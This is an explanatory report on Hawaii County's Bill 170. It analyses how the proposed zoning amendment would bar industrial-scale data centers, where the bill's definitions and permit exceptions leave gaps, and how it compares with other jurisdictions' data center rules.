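# Hawaii County's proposed ban on large data centers

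## What Hawaii County proposed and where the bill stands

Bill 170 would amend the zoning code of Hawaii County, which governs the Big Island, to specify that industrial-scale data centers are not a permitted use of land anywhere in the county. These are the very large computing plants behind cloud services and artificial intelligence. Council Member Heather Kimball introduced the bill in mid-2026. At the time, the state had no such plants, and the county's planning director knew of no application to build one on the island.

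The bill defines data centers separately from "data processing facilities," which the existing code allows in one kind of zone, the industrial-commercial mixed-use (MCX) district. Without that distinction, a developer might argue that a data center is just a large data processing facility. Big Island Video News' *Data Centers on Hawaiʻi County Council Agenda This Week* (2026) quoted the draft before its first hearing, including a purpose clause that describes data centers as "not permitted in the County." Press reports fairly call this a ban, but *Big Island Wants To Ban Big Data Centers* (Cozloff, 2026), published by the nonprofit newsroom Honolulu Civil Beat, notes that a developer could still apply for a special permit, which grants case-by-case permission for a use the zoning rules do not otherwise allow.

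As of December 5, 2026, it is unclear whether Bill 170 has passed. *Hawaiʻi County lawmakers work to make data center ban airtight* (Harriman-Pote, 2026), a Hawaii Public Radio report, still described it as a proposal on November 25. A week later the outgoing county council passed six bills on final votes, which may have included Bill 170. If not, the bill goes to a council with four new members, who take office on December 7.

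### One island, one council, two planning commissions

Hawaii County covers the whole island of Hawaii, which most people call the Big Island. The island has no town governments with their own zoning codes, so one nine-member council writes the zoning rules for Hilo, Kailua-Kona and the ranch and farm country between them. Red Tape Recordings' *Hawaii County Council* (2026), a transcript of the September 2 meeting, lists Holeka Goro Inaba as chair and Dennis Onishi as vice-chair.

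A county bill must pass two votes of the full council, a first reading and a "second and final" reading, before it becomes a numbered ordinance. The votes can be just two weeks apart. According to legal notices in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2026), Bill 137, which rezoned a few acres in the Puna district, passed first reading on April 8 and final reading on April 22. Many of the votes in those notices are unanimous, but land use can divide the council. In May the council split six to three on the first reading of a new General Plan for the county, with Kimball in the majority.

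Bill 170 has gone through a longer process than that because the council sent it out for advice before voting on it. The county has two planning commissions. The Windward commission covers the east side of the island, which faces the trade winds, and meets in Hilo. The Leeward commission covers the west side, and the Leeward Planning Commission's *Agenda* (2026) for August 20 lists the West Hawaii Civic Center in Kailua-Kona as its meeting place.

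Most of the commissions' work concerns single properties. On the day the Windward commission first took up Bill 170, it also considered a three-bedroom bed and breakfast, a medical clinic of about 40,000 square feet and a three-story self-storage warehouse of about 98,500 square feet. The commissions advise the council on changes to the zoning code itself, but the council makes the decision. Big Island Video News' *Leeward Planning Commission Special Meeting for Bill 147* (2026) shows this process for a different bill, on vacation rentals. The planning director recommended that both commissions support that bill, and both had until August 8 to send the council their own recommendations.

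Planning director Jeff Darrow heads the department that would receive any application for a data center, so Darrow's statements to the council are the best available evidence on whether anyone wants to build one.

### The data centers Hawaii already has

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers for storing and processing data, along with their power supplies, cooling equipment and network connections. The industry usually gives a data center's size in megawatts (MW) of electricity, because power is a more informative measure than floor area. Megawatts measure how fast a facility uses electricity. The total it uses also depends on how long it runs, and data centers run day and night. One megawatt is a million watts, enough to run about 670 electric kettles at once, at about 1,500 watts each.

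"Hyperscale" is the industry's term for the very large data centers that serve cloud computing and AI. They usually draw tens to hundreds of megawatts. The term has no sharp lower limit, though some governments have set thresholds for their own purposes. Beth Fukumoto, a former Hawaii state representative, wrote in a February 2026 Civil Beat column that Texas treats any facility using more than 75 MW as a "large load." Such a facility must join demand management programs and install equipment that can shut it off when the grid is short of power.

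Hawaii has nothing close to a hyperscale data center by that measure or any similar one. Cozloff reported in October that the state had none yet. Hawaii does have smaller data centers, although people sometimes mistakenly say it has no data centers at all, and the bill's wording has to account for them.

Two of them are on the Big Island. The University of Hawaii at Hilo has a data center on its campus that supports research by students and faculty, and the telephone and internet company Hawaiian Telcom has one at Kawaihae, a harbor on the northwest coast. Harriman-Pote (2026) reported in *Hawaiʻi County moves to block data centers*, an article on the bill's first hearing, that the university's center falls under an exemption for data centers that serve public institutions, and that Hawaiian Telcom's could carry on as it is because the bill would not apply retroactively. That protection would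 not necessarily extend to a new Hawaiian Telcom center.

Oahu, where Honolulu is, also has commercial facilities. AlohaNAP is in the first phase of an expansion that adds 1.5 MW of capacity, and it plans a campus of several buildings. Fukumoto cites it as proof that data center growth in Hawaii is "real, not just a possibility." The expansion does show growth, but it would take fifty additions of that size to reach the Texas threshold. The 1.5 MW figure covers only the new capacity, not the site's total. Neither Harriman-Pote nor Cozloff gives a figure in megawatts for the two Big Island facilities.

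Servpac, another operator in the state, defends the local industry in *The future of Data Centers and AI in Hawaii*. It argues that a shared facility like its MTP Data Center replaces hundreds of inefficient server rooms that individual businesses would otherwise run. Servpac has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the service. Still, the kind of data center it describes mainly moves existing local computing into one building, which is very different from serving AI users around the world.

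Google plans to build a cable landing station on Oahu, and the University of Hawaii has approved a lease for it at the university's West Oahu campus. A landing station is where an undersea fiber-optic cable comes ashore and joins the network on land. This one will link Hawaii with Japan, Australia and the US mainland. It will pass data along and doesn't need rows of computers to process it. Bill 170 could not apply to the station because Oahu is outside Hawaii County. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a similar station on the Big Island, since the draft definition of a data center includes facilities for the "transmission" of data.

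The state government has had little success courting large data centers, but it has not restricted them either. Senate Bill 338 would have revived a tax credit for technology infrastructure and extended it to data servers. Fukumoto reports that the bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House, waiting for a Finance Committee hearing. In 2026 senators took up a more cautious measure, a resolution asking the Hawaii State Energy Office to convene a working group on how large data centers would affect utilities, ratepayers, natural resources and climate goals. The committee report, Hawaii Senate's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3481*, lists support from the group Climate Protectors Hawaii and one individual, plus comments from the energy office and the Public Utilities Commission. In October Cozloff still described the state as only beginning to study the issue, so for now the counties are writing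 the rules.

### The July hearing

Bill 170 had its first hearing on July 7, 2026, in Hilo, before the council's Policy Committee on Planning, Land Use, and Economic Development. Many testifiers strongly opposed data centers on the island, according to Big Island Video News' *Hawaiʻi County Council Forwards Data Center Bill To Planning Commissions* (2026). Neither that report nor Harriman-Pote's mentions anyone who spoke in favor of building one.

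Kimball told the committee that the county code already bars any use it does not list, so the bill would clarify the law more than change it. Council Member Michelle Galimba objected that what data centers need is "just not appropriate for the kind of resources that we have."

Darrow, the planning director, told members that no data center had requested a permit from the department, to Darrow's knowledge, though people had asked about the process.

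An inquiry is free and does not commit a developer to anything, and Darrow did not say who had asked or how large a project they had in mind. Still, there were inquiries, so the idea of a data center on the Big Island did not come only from the council. Darrow's statement covers the situation only as of July 7. An application filed in the autumn would matter considerably, because a developer who is far enough along can sometimes claim protection from later rule changes.

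The committee voted to refer the bill to the two planning commissions and was to hold another hearing once they had discussed it. The county had not yet approved a ban. Neither outlet gave a vote tally. Kimball especially wanted the commissions' help with the wording. Kimball was open to "more specificity, more clarification," but wary of a definition so exact that some future project would fall outside it.

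### The planning commissions

The Windward Planning Commission's *Agenda* (2026) for September 3 lists Bill 170, initiated by the County Council, under new business. Cozloff reported that the commission heard the bill a second time on October 1, so it evidently did not finish its review at the first meeting.

The Windward Planning Commission's *Agenda* (2026) for October 1 does not include Bill 170, although Civil Beat reported that the commission had carried the bill over to that day. The notice is dated September 4, one day after the first hearing, so the county most likely prepared it before the commission carried the bill over. There is no good reason to doubt the date Civil Beat gives.

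In July, the testimony was about whether the island should have data centers. By October the argument had shifted, and Cozloff found that members of the public, officials and state representatives could not agree on how to define a large data center, or on whether such facilities threatened the island at all. A week later, D'Attaray (2026) reported in *Hawaii's Big Island Tackles Data Centers and Definitions*, published by the trade news site Broadband Breakfast, that some people did not want a ban so broad that it would exclude vital facilities. Someone could object to the bill's reach for that reason and still not want a hyperscale data center on the island.

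The Leeward commission had not yet taken up the bill when Cozloff wrote on October 7. It is unclear what happened there, what the two commissions recommended to the council, or how their members voted. The council would have had the final say regardless, but two favorable recommendations would suggest that the commissioners had agreed on a workable definition, while a split between east and west would have left the council to resolve the problem.

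### November and December

By late November the bill was back with the council. Harriman-Pote reported on November 25 that it would "explicitly prohibit" the permitting and construction of industrial-scale data centers, and the headline described county lawmakers as working to make the ban "airtight." That language is stronger than the July draft's, which put the prohibition in the statement of purpose and changed the code only by revising one definition and adding another. Members may have amended the text after July, or "explicitly prohibit" may be the reporter's summary of what the bill was always meant to do.

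Cozloff wrote in October that no other county in the state had proposed regulations. But on the same day as Harriman-Pote's report, the Maui County Council voted 9-0 to send a two-year data center moratorium bill to its planning commissions, according to Maui Now's *Maui County Council refers two-year data center moratorium bill to planning commissions* (2026).

On December 2, the Hawaii County Council held a special meeting, the last for its departing members, with eight bills up for second and final reading. Big Island Now's *Hawai‘i County Council wraps up some bills, delays others* (2026) reported that six passed and that the council postponed the other two, Bill 183 on sewer rates and Bill 207 on affordable housing. Bill 170 therefore either passed or was not up for a final vote that day.

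It is possible that Bill 170 passed on December 2, but it would have had to move quickly. A bill can go from first to final reading in two weeks, as Bill 137 did in April, so a first reading in mid-November would have left enough time. But Bill 170 also had to go back through committee after the Leeward commission finished with it, and members were apparently still tightening the ban a week before the meeting.

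The county's legal notices should eventually settle the matter. In the spring of 2026, notices of bills that had passed final reading were dated 30 to 44 days after the vote. At that pace, the notice for the December 2 bills would appear in the first half of January 2027.

If Bill 170 did not pass, the new council could still take it up, just as members who postponed the sewer and housing bills left both to their successors. Zed Kaʻapana Aki, Lloyd Enriquez, Manu Powers and Ikaika Rodenhurst join the council on December 7. Those leaving include Ashley Kierkiewicz, Matt Kanealiʻi-Kleinfelder and Rebecca Villegas. The new council's vote is hard to predict because nearly half the seats are changing hands and there is no roll call on Bill 170 to go by. The new council's next meeting is on December 16.

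## How the zoning code would keep large data centers out

Bill 170 would rely on an existing rule in Hawaii County's zoning code. The code sorts land into districts, such as single-family residential, agricultural and general industrial, and lists the uses permitted in each. Under Section 25-4-4 of Hawaiʻi County's *Chapter 25 Zoning*, any use not on a district's list is "a prohibited use within that district, except as otherwise provided in this chapter."

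The MCX district's list of permitted uses, for example, has 57 entries, including art galleries, car washes, warehouses and kennels in soundproofed buildings. It includes light manufacturing but not general manufacturing, the category that covers metal production. A steel mill therefore can't go on MCX land, even though the MCX rules don't mention steel. Cozloff found that the zoning codes of Maui, Kauai and Honolulu counties also prohibit uses they don't list.

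Under this rule, a county doesn't have to foresee every business it might not want. The rule works less well when a new kind of business resembles one already on the list, because whether it is allowed then depends on what the listed terms mean.

The rule also doesn't apply to computers that only support another activity. The code allows accessory uses, which are customarily associated with a main use and subordinate to it on the same site, so a hotel or hospital doesn't need a separate listing for its server room.

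### The gap in the MCX district

Data processing facilities are on the MCX list. The code defines them as establishments primarily involved in compiling, storing and maintaining digital information "utilizing a mainframe computer." A mainframe is the kind of large central computer that banks, airlines and government offices have long used for bulk record-keeping. The code's definitions section goes back to 1996, when a typical data processing facility might have been a building where a bank kept its accounts.

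A developer could argue that a large data center fits this definition because data centers store digital information and the definition doesn't limit floor area, electricity use or water use. The county could reply that a modern data center runs on thousands of networked servers instead of a mainframe, and that a center built to train AI models mainly performs calculations and keeps few records. The county has the better argument based on the wording alone. But a strict reading of "mainframe" would leave the listing covering almost nothing that anyone would build today, so an official or a judge might prefer a broader reading.

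Harriman-Pote's July report called the gap a "loophole." A developer who wanted to build a data center in an industrial area would need the planning director to accept that the project was a data processing facility, so Cozloff was too confident in writing that the developer "would just need to apply." Still, one official's reading of a decades-old definition is weak protection against a very large project.

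The county reprinted the pages with the definition and the MCX list in a January 2026 supplement, Hawaiʻi County's *Hawai‘i County Code 1983 (2016 Edition)* (2026), so details may differ from the September 2024 text described here. Data processing facilities were still permitted in MCX districts in July 2026, according to Bill 170's purpose clause.

### What the bill changes

The Windward Planning Commission's September notice describes Bill 170 as an amendment to Article 1 of the zoning chapter, which contains the definitions. The version the commission received did not change the lists of permitted uses in Article 5, the rule for unlisted uses in Article 4, or the permit rules in Article 2.

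The bill would revise the old definition and add one for data centers, based on "industrial-scale" computing and unusually heavy supporting infrastructure. The distinction is meant to keep data centers from passing as a permitted use "due to their similarities with data processing facilities," according to the bill's purpose clause, which Big Island Video News quoted in July.

The council can ban data centers by changing the definitions in Article 1, without adding an explicit prohibition. The MCX district's list of permitted uses includes "data processing facilities," and Article 1 determines what that term covers. If Article 1 treats data centers as a different use, the MCX listing will no longer cover them. No other district lists data centers, so Section 25-4-4 would then prohibit them in every district.

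The purpose clause adds that the new definition "does not encourage or allow the permitting of data centers." Without that statement, someone might read the definition as a first step toward allowing them, since it may seem odd to define a use and then leave it off every list.

Unless the revised definition of a data processing facility expressly excludes data centers, a large project could meet both definitions, and its developer could still claim the MCX listing. The purpose clause would count against that claim, but printed codes often omit such clauses, and judges usually treat them as evidence of what lawmakers intended and give them less weight than the rules themselves.

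One sentence prohibiting data centers in all districts would remove the problem, and council members may have added one by November.

### A 50 MW application under the existing code

Suppose a company owns land in an MCX district in Hilo and wants to build a 50 MW data center there.

Under the existing code, the company would apply to the planning director for plan approval, a review of site and building plans that every new structure in an MCX district needs. The director has 15 days to check that the application is complete and must decide within 30 days of accepting it. If the director misses the 30-day deadline, the application counts as approved.

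The director's first and most important decision would be whether the project is a data processing facility. If the director decides it isn't, the not-listed rule applies and the company can appeal. If the director decides it is, the rest of the review concerns how the project fits its site.

The review criteria include light and air, traffic, parking, landscaping, the screening of unsightly areas, and dust, noise and odor. They do not include electricity demand or water supply. The director can impose conditions, and one on noise could matter for a plant with large cooling fans. The building could be no taller than 45 feet and would have to be at least 20 feet from the front of the lot. The company would also need the county's public works director to approve a drainage plan.

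Neither the council nor a planning commission would vote on the project. Plan approval requires no public hearing, no sign on the property and no letters to the neighbors, although the director publishes a list of accepted applications in newspapers twice a month. A neighbor could appeal an approval to the county's board of appeals within 30 days, but only by showing a direct interest clearly different from the general public's.

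This fast route exists only for land that is already zoned MCX. A company that needed to rezone its land first would face a planning commission hearing and a council vote, and the council could attach conditions. The code also generally forbids a rezoning unless the county water department can supply the project or the developer's conditions include the necessary water improvements. Land zoned MCX has already been through that water review, so the zoning code would not require another one for a project that needs far more water than anyone expected at the time of the rezoning.

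Conditions from an earlier rezoning can still bind the land. For example, the council rezoned a lot of about half an acre on Kalanikoa Street in Hilo to MCX in 2021. The Windward commission's September agenda includes the owner's request for seven more years to meet a condition on completing construction.

### The same application under Bill 170

If Bill 170 were law, the company could file the same plans, but the director would have to decide whether the project was a data center. That decision would be easy for a 50 MW facility but much harder for one of 2 or 3 MW.

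Once the director classified the project as a data center, the code would prohibit it on MCX land, even with better landscaping or quieter fans. Under Section 25-2-2, any permit that conflicts with the zoning code is void. Rezoning the land to another existing district wouldn't allow it either, because no district lists data centers.

The company could appeal the director's classification to the board of appeals, where it would have the burden of proof, and then to the state's third circuit court. It could also ask the council to change the code again, which a majority of any later council could do by ordinance.

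The county can enforce the zoning code mainly by refusing the permits a company needs to build a data center, or by asking a court for an injunction. The director can also impose civil fines of up to $500 a day for violations, but a company operating a 50 MW data center could treat that amount, about $180,000 a year, as a minor expense.

Under the existing code, the director might have to approve a huge project after reviewing its parking and landscaping. Bill 170 would change that result, and the director would mainly have to decide whether the project meets a definition.

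### The special permit

The exception Cozloff reported is for a "special use permit," which could mean either the zoning code's "use permit" or the "special permit" under state law that the code also mentions. It almost certainly does not mean a variance, which landowners often seek from rules such as those on setbacks, because Section 25-2-50 forbids using a variance to introduce a use that the district does not permit.

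#### The county use permit

Most use permits are for activities that the code names, such as schools or medical clinics in residential districts. But the list ends with a catch-all for "unusual and reasonable uses" that the code doesn't specifically permit in any district. Bill 170 would make data centers fit this category better than they do now. A developer who claims that a data center is a data processing facility, which the code already permits, can't easily also call it an unlisted use. The bill would remove this difficulty by making data centers an unlisted use in every district.

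Such a permit would be hard to get. The planning director would have to approve the use, the council would have to agree by resolution, and the planning commission would have to grant the permit after a public hearing. The company would also have to notify nearby landowners and post a sign on the property.

The commission would need to find that the use is consistent with the general purpose of the district, the purpose of the zoning code and the county's general plan. It would also need to find that the use would not materially harm the public welfare, substantially harm the community's character or surrounding properties, or unreasonably burden public agencies that provide roads, water, sewers and other services.

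A 50 MW data center would have particular trouble with the requirement that the commission find the project consistent with the zoning code's purpose, because the council would have just amended the code to keep such projects out. The requirement on public services applies less clearly to the strain on the grid, because a private utility supplies the island's electricity, but the commission could consider that strain as a matter of public welfare.

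The council's power to refuse is the strongest safeguard. Even with this exception, Bill 170 would move the decision on a large MCX project from one appointed official to a process in which the elected council has a veto.

#### The state special permit

Hawaii's land use law divides the state into urban, rural, agricultural and conservation districts, which are separate from the counties' zoning districts. Section 205-6 of the law, in the Hawaii Land Use Commission's *Chapter 205* (2023), allows special permits for unusual and reasonable uses of agricultural or rural land that would promote the law's objectives. The county planning commission decides whether to grant a permit, and a project on more than 15 acres also needs approval from the state Land Use Commission.

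The county often handles special permits for modest projects. For example, the Windward commission's September agenda included a request for a special permit to build an access driveway for a medical center. A data center would be a very different project, but its developer could apply for the same type of permit.

Section 25-4-5 of the Hawaiʻi County code treats any use allowed by a state special permit as a permitted use. A data center with such a permit would therefore be exempt from the rule against unlisted uses, without a council vote. This makes agricultural land a more serious loophole in the ban than MCX land, where the catch-all use permit would require the council's consent.

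The county's rules for farm tourism show where each permit applies. An operation that doesn't meet the standard rules needs a special permit in the state's agricultural or rural districts and a use permit in the urban district. MCX land normally lies in the urban district, so the company in the example would need a use permit there, or a special permit if it moved the project to farmland. Cozloff's phrase is closer to the name of the state permit, but both permits appear to have been available under the September version of the bill.

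Conservation land is another exception, but a less likely one. *§205-5 Zoning* of the Hawaii Revised Statutes puts that land under the state Department of Land and Natural Resources instead of county zoning, and Section 25-4-5 of the county code also accepts permits from the state's land board. The county could object to a data center on conservation land, but Bill 170 would not give it the power to stop one.

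#### Whether the council closed these routes

Harriman-Pote's November report mentioned permitting as well as construction, so members may have been trying to address permits as well as definitions. This doesn't show that they closed either route.

To block approval through the county, the council could exclude data centers from the catch-all for use permits. Prohibiting data centers alone might not be enough, because a prohibited use is still one that the code does not specifically permit, so the catch-all could still apply. The council might also need to review Section 25-6-5, which sets a procedure for planned unit developments that include a use the district does not permit.

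The state route would be harder to close. The county can't repeal a state permit, but it could try to change Section 25-4-5 so that a special permit for a data center no longer overrides the county's own list. A developer would probably challenge that change in court.

#### Whether "ban" is the right word

Bill 170 would not allow a large data center in any zoning district, and the planning director could not approve one through the ordinary process. A developer would have to persuade officials to make an exception. "Ban" is still a fair word for the bill, since many zoning prohibitions work this way. "Restriction" would be too weak because it suggests that a developer could comply by building a quieter or more efficient plant.

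In Kimball's view, the code already excludes data centers. If that is correct, Bill 170 would mainly make an existing ban easier to enforce. This could still make a large practical difference, because a developer can plausibly argue that the existing code allows data centers, and the bill would remove most of the basis for that argument.

### Facilities already operating

Bill 170 would not apply retroactively, so the island's existing data centers could keep running. The zoning code already has rules for nonconforming uses, which were lawful when they began but no longer fit their district.

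Hawaiian Telcom's center at Kawaihae would need this protection only if it met the bill's definition of a data center. If it did, the company could keep running it and expand within the existing building, but generally could not spread onto more land. The center's electricity use could still grow considerably, because the company could replace old servers with new ones that do more work and draw more power in the same space.

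The protection has other limits:

- The company would lose it if the use stopped for 12 months in a row.
- If damage reached half of the building's replacement value, the company could not restore the damaged part for use as a data center. After lesser damage, it could rebuild within a year.
- Maintenance and repairs to the building could not exceed 25 percent of its replacement value in a calendar year.

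The limit on repairs applies to the building, so it probably would not restrict ordinary replacement of computers. The rule on damage could matter more because the island has earthquakes, lava flows and tsunamis. An exception also lets telephone facilities from before May 24, 1967, expand onto more land, but it would help Hawaiian Telcom only if the Kawaihae site included a facility that old.

The University of Hawaii at Hilo has a stronger position. Bill 170 exempts public institutions, and the code separately permits public uses in every district, subject to plan approval. A public use is one that the federal, state or county government conducts to carry out a public function. This permission could also cover a new government data center, unless the council wrote the ban to override it. Buildings that the government leases to private businesses do not count as public uses, so a technology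 company could not qualify just by renting a state building.

Section 25-4-1 would also let a developer finish a data center if construction lawfully began before the code changed. The code defines the beginning of construction as fastening building materials permanently in place, so buying land or filing an application would not count. A developer at an earlier stage would have to rely on the separate doctrine of vested rights.

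The council might also be able to phase out existing data centers. The 2005 text of the state law on county zoning (Hawaii Revised Statutes, *HRS 0046 0004*) allowed nonconforming uses to be phased out over a reasonable period in certain areas, including commercial and industrial ones. No published description of Bill 170 mentions such a plan.

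## What counts as a large data center

Bill 170 would prohibit data centers while still allowing data processing facilities in MCX districts, so the planning director would need a way to tell them apart. The July draft, as quoted by Big Island Video News, defines a data center as a facility for the "industrial-scale operation of computer systems and associated equipment" to process, compute, transmit or disseminate digital data. To meet the definition, its supporting infrastructure must also exceed what is "typically accessory or incidental to office, commercial, or public institutional uses."

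A facility counts as a large data center only if it meets both the scale test and the infrastructure test. The draft gives no numbers for either test, such as a minimum for megawatts, floor area, water use or servers.

The wording matters much more for facilities of roughly 1 to 10 MW than for hyperscale data centers. The developer of a 50 MW data center would have little chance of persuading the director, or later a judge, that it fell short of industrial scale. A Hawaii company is most likely to build in the 1 to 10 MW range. AlohaNAP's expansion on Oahu, for example, adds 1.5 MW.

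### What the two tests could mean

"Industrial-scale" could describe a facility's size or the way it operates. A 2 MW center is tiny by the industry's standards, so its owner could reasonably argue that it isn't industrial in size. But the same center runs day and night with its own cooling plant and generators, as a factory does. In a primer for county officials, the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) likewise wrote that data centers often look like office buildings but have operations and infrastructure needs closer to a factory's.

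The infrastructure test is easier to apply, but it is ambiguous too. "Supporting infrastructure" presumably includes electrical equipment, cooling and backup power. A large resort on the Kohala coast, which is also a commercial use, has transformers, chillers and standby generators. The draft doesn't specify whether the director should compare the kinds of equipment or the amount relative to the size of the building. A 2 MW data center might have no kind of equipment that a resort lacks, but it would have far more equipment than is normal for a building of its size.

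The infrastructure test adds very little for big projects, because any industrial-scale computer operation needs more power and cooling than an office. It mainly protects smaller projects, by giving the director a reason to exclude a busy server room in an ordinary building from the definition.

The list of activities omits storage, which is odd for a definition of a data center. Kimball may have meant to leave storage in the permitted category, since the existing definition of a data processing facility covers storing digital information. A developer could try to exploit the omission by describing a large cloud facility as a storage site. That argument would be weak, because a cloud facility also transmits the data it stores, but the council could rule it out by adding storage to the list.

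### Where the wording came from

Kimball told the committee in July that the definition came from NACo. The wording does not appear in NACo's primer, which describes data centers as "specialized facilities designed to store, process and transmit digital information." That description has no criteria for scale or infrastructure, so it would fit a small server building as well as a hyperscale plant. The primer is general guidance, not a model ordinance, and in the web version NACo states that it doesn't endorse any approach it presents over the others.

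Kimball may still have found the wording through the association, in another county's definition. NACo's *Data Center Resource Hub* links to local ordinances from Pennsylvania and Arizona and directs members to an exchange where county officials share information about their own rules.

The definition's origin matters because "industrial-scale" is so open to interpretation. If another county had applied the same definition for several years, Hawaii County's planning director could look at which projects the definition had covered there. Kimball's attribution doesn't show that any county has applied it for that long.

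### The case for leaving it broad

Kimball's concern that an exact definition could miss some future project is reasonable, particularly if the definition relies on a numerical limit. If the council banned data centers of 10 MW or more, a developer could propose one of 9.9 MW.

But the county's rule against unlisted uses already reduces this risk. A project that fell outside the new definition would still need to fit a use on some district's list, most likely the data processing facility. Defining data centers is therefore less essential to a ban in Hawaii County than in New Orleans. Axios' *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban* (2026) quotes that city's council president, JP Morrell, as saying, "To ban data centers, you have to define them." A proposed data center there had exposed gaps in the zoning law.

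The council could therefore get most of the protection Kimball wanted by narrowing the permitted category, for example by limiting data processing facilities to a certain electrical capacity. A larger facility would then be an unlisted use, whatever its developer called it.

The July draft seems to take a different approach. Harriman-Pote reported that the bill would clarify that the older category excludes data centers meant to process and share data on an industrial scale. If so, the same undefined phrase would determine both what the county prohibits and what it still allows. The uncertainty mostly affects local companies with small projects, because the ban would cover a hyperscale data center under any plausible reading.

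### The commissions and the later drafts

This helps explain why the planning commissions' review became an argument over definitions. D'Attaray listed Hawaiian Telcom among the subjects of the October article on the fear of excluding vital facilities. That doesn't show what position the company took, but it is likely to be concerned, because telephone and internet companies transmit data, the definition includes "transmission," and their equipment needs reliable backup power.

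Commissioners also had a practical reason to want clearer wording. A planning director can look up a building's height on a plan but would have to judge whether the building is "industrial-scale," and two directors could disagree about the same building.

The July wording is the latest the press has quoted. On November 25, Harriman-Pote still called the data centers the bill would prohibit "industrial-scale", so the scale test was probably still in the bill. It is unclear whether council members had added a numerical threshold, a list of exemptions or a rule for linked buildings by then. Any of these would change the answers to the cases below.

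### Hard cases under the July definition

#### The university's data center in Hilo

The definition mentions public institutions only as a benchmark for the infrastructure test, alongside offices and commercial uses. It does not explicitly state the exemption for them that Harriman-Pote reported in July.

The university's existing center probably falls outside the definition of a data center, because research universities typically have computer rooms with their own cooling and backup power. A 20 MW supercomputer for AI research would also serve a public institution, but it would need far more infrastructure than a campus typically has. It would therefore meet the definition if "public institutional uses" is only a benchmark, which is the more natural reading of the text.

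The university may not need the exemption, since the zoning code separately permits public uses in every district. A private company that stored government records in its own building would have more at stake, because it would not be a public institution and the benchmark would give it no special protection.

#### An expansion at Kawaihae

Hawaiian Telcom's existing center can keep operating. If the company put up a second building of 2 MW on another lot, that building would probably meet the infrastructure test, because its main purpose would be to run computers and it would have more cooling and backup power than an office of the same size. The outcome would then depend on whether 2 MW is "industrial-scale," which the draft leaves open.

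This hard case matters most because it is the most likely to come up. A local company could spend money on land and engineering before learning whether the county considered its project a data center.

#### A cable landing station

A landing station would probably fall outside the definition because it does relatively little computing, which makes it hard to describe as an industrial-scale operation of computer systems. But it needs backup power that an ordinary office doesn't have, and its whole purpose is transmission, so an opponent could argue from the word "transmission" that the definition covers it.

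The *Data Center Ordinance Draft* (2026) for Birmingham, Alabama, has a separate term, "fiber hut," for an enclosed structure that routes or amplifies signals but contains no data storage servers. According to Virginia Business, the Virginia Beach council asked staff to draft a ban on data centers that would instead require conditional-use permits for subsea cable landing sites and for colocation facilities, which rent space to customers who bring their own servers. A similar permit requirement on the Big Island could also let the county review a small commercial center at Kawaihae instead of prohibiting it.

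#### Observatory computing

The telescopes on Maunakea produce large amounts of data, some of which could be processed in buildings lower on the island. *Construction Of Military Data Center On Maui Alarms Residents* (Nolan, 2026) described a nearly $100 million military lab and data center that would work with seven proposed telescopes near the summit of Haleakalā. The federal government could claim that a comparable building on the Big Island is a public use.

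A private nonprofit runs the W. M. Keck Observatory from its headquarters in Waimea. Computers inside the headquarters would be accessory to the observatory. A separate building where the nonprofit processed data for several telescopes would be harder to classify, because computing would be its main activity and a nonprofit is not clearly a public institution.

#### A hospital server room

A hospital is the easiest case because its computers support patient care in the same building, and the definition compares a facility's infrastructure with what is normally accessory to such uses. A hospital also has backup generators for reasons unrelated to data. The answer would be less certain if several hospitals moved their records to a shared building elsewhere on the island.

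#### A cryptocurrency mine

Cryptocurrency miners run large numbers of specialized computers that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. The definition includes "computing," so it covers mining if the mine is big enough. A miner's best argument against being covered would be that its infrastructure isn't unusual. A mine can operate in a warehouse with fans and no backup generators, because an outage costs it only the income from those hours. But it would still need a very large electrical connection, which the director could reasonably count as unusual infrastructure.

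The *Data Center Ordinance* (2026) of Mercer County, North Dakota, names digital asset mining in its definition, which avoids the question of whether mining counts as a data center. Hawaii County may not need to do this, because a digital asset mining operation would be hard to classify as a data processing facility.

#### A large site in small pieces

The July definition refers to a "facility" without specifying whether that means one building or a whole campus. A developer could divide a 48 MW project into twelve 4 MW buildings on separate lots and apply for them one at a time. The director could reasonably treat them as one facility, but the developer could argue that each building is reviewed on its own lot under the zoning code. The council could settle this by adding a sentence about linked buildings, which is probably the most useful addition it could make.

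### Other ways to draw the line

Maine, Coachella and Utah offer alternatives. Maine's 2026 bill set a 20 MW threshold. Coachella, a city in Southern California, drafted a ban on data centers of any size, with a list of exemptions. Utah legislators considered a definition that sorts data centers by power, starting at 10 MW, and counts certain linked buildings as one facility.

The following table applies each approach to the Big Island. "Banned" means the project would fall into the prohibited category. The Utah column assumes the county would ban any data center of 10 MW or more, although the Utah proposal only defines terms.

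| Project | Bill 170, July draft | 20 MW threshold | Coachella's exemptions | Utah's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University's existing center in Hilo | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| New 2 MW center at Kawaihae | Unclear | Not banned | Probably banned | Not banned |
| Cable landing station | Probably not banned | Not banned | Depends on the rest of the code | Not banned |
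| Private 3 MW center for several observatories | Unclear | Not banned | Probably banned | Not banned |
| Hospital server room | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| 15 MW cryptocurrency mine | Probably banned | Not banned | Probably banned | Banned |
| Twelve 4 MW buildings with unrelated owners and operators | Unclear | Not banned unless the county adds them together | Probably banned | Not banned |

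#### A power threshold

Maine's bill would have blocked approval of any data center with a load of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027 (Palanza, *Temporary Block on AI Data Centers Heads to Gov. Janet Mills’ Desk*, 2026). The governor vetoed it on April 24 (Science Friday, *Maine nearly became the first state to ban data centers*, 2026).

A numerical threshold makes it easier to predict whether a project will be allowed. Hawaiian Telcom would know before buying land that a 2 MW building was acceptable. But governments and developers have very different ideas of what is large. A company proposing a 20 MW data center in Holyoke, Massachusetts, called it a "micro facility," according to WAMC's *Holyoke councilors mull data center ban as developer seeks former complex* (2026). In Montgomery County, Maryland, *ZTA 26-01* (Balcombe, Fani-Gonzalez and Sayles) proposed a definition that started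 above 20 MW. The county later settled on at least 25 MW for a facility or group of facilities (S&P Global, 2026).

These places are connected to large mainland grids, but the Big Island has only its own grid. A 20 MW threshold would be a serious failure for a bill meant to keep out industrial-scale computing, because it would allow a 19 MW data center on the island, more than twelve times the size of AlohaNAP's expansion.

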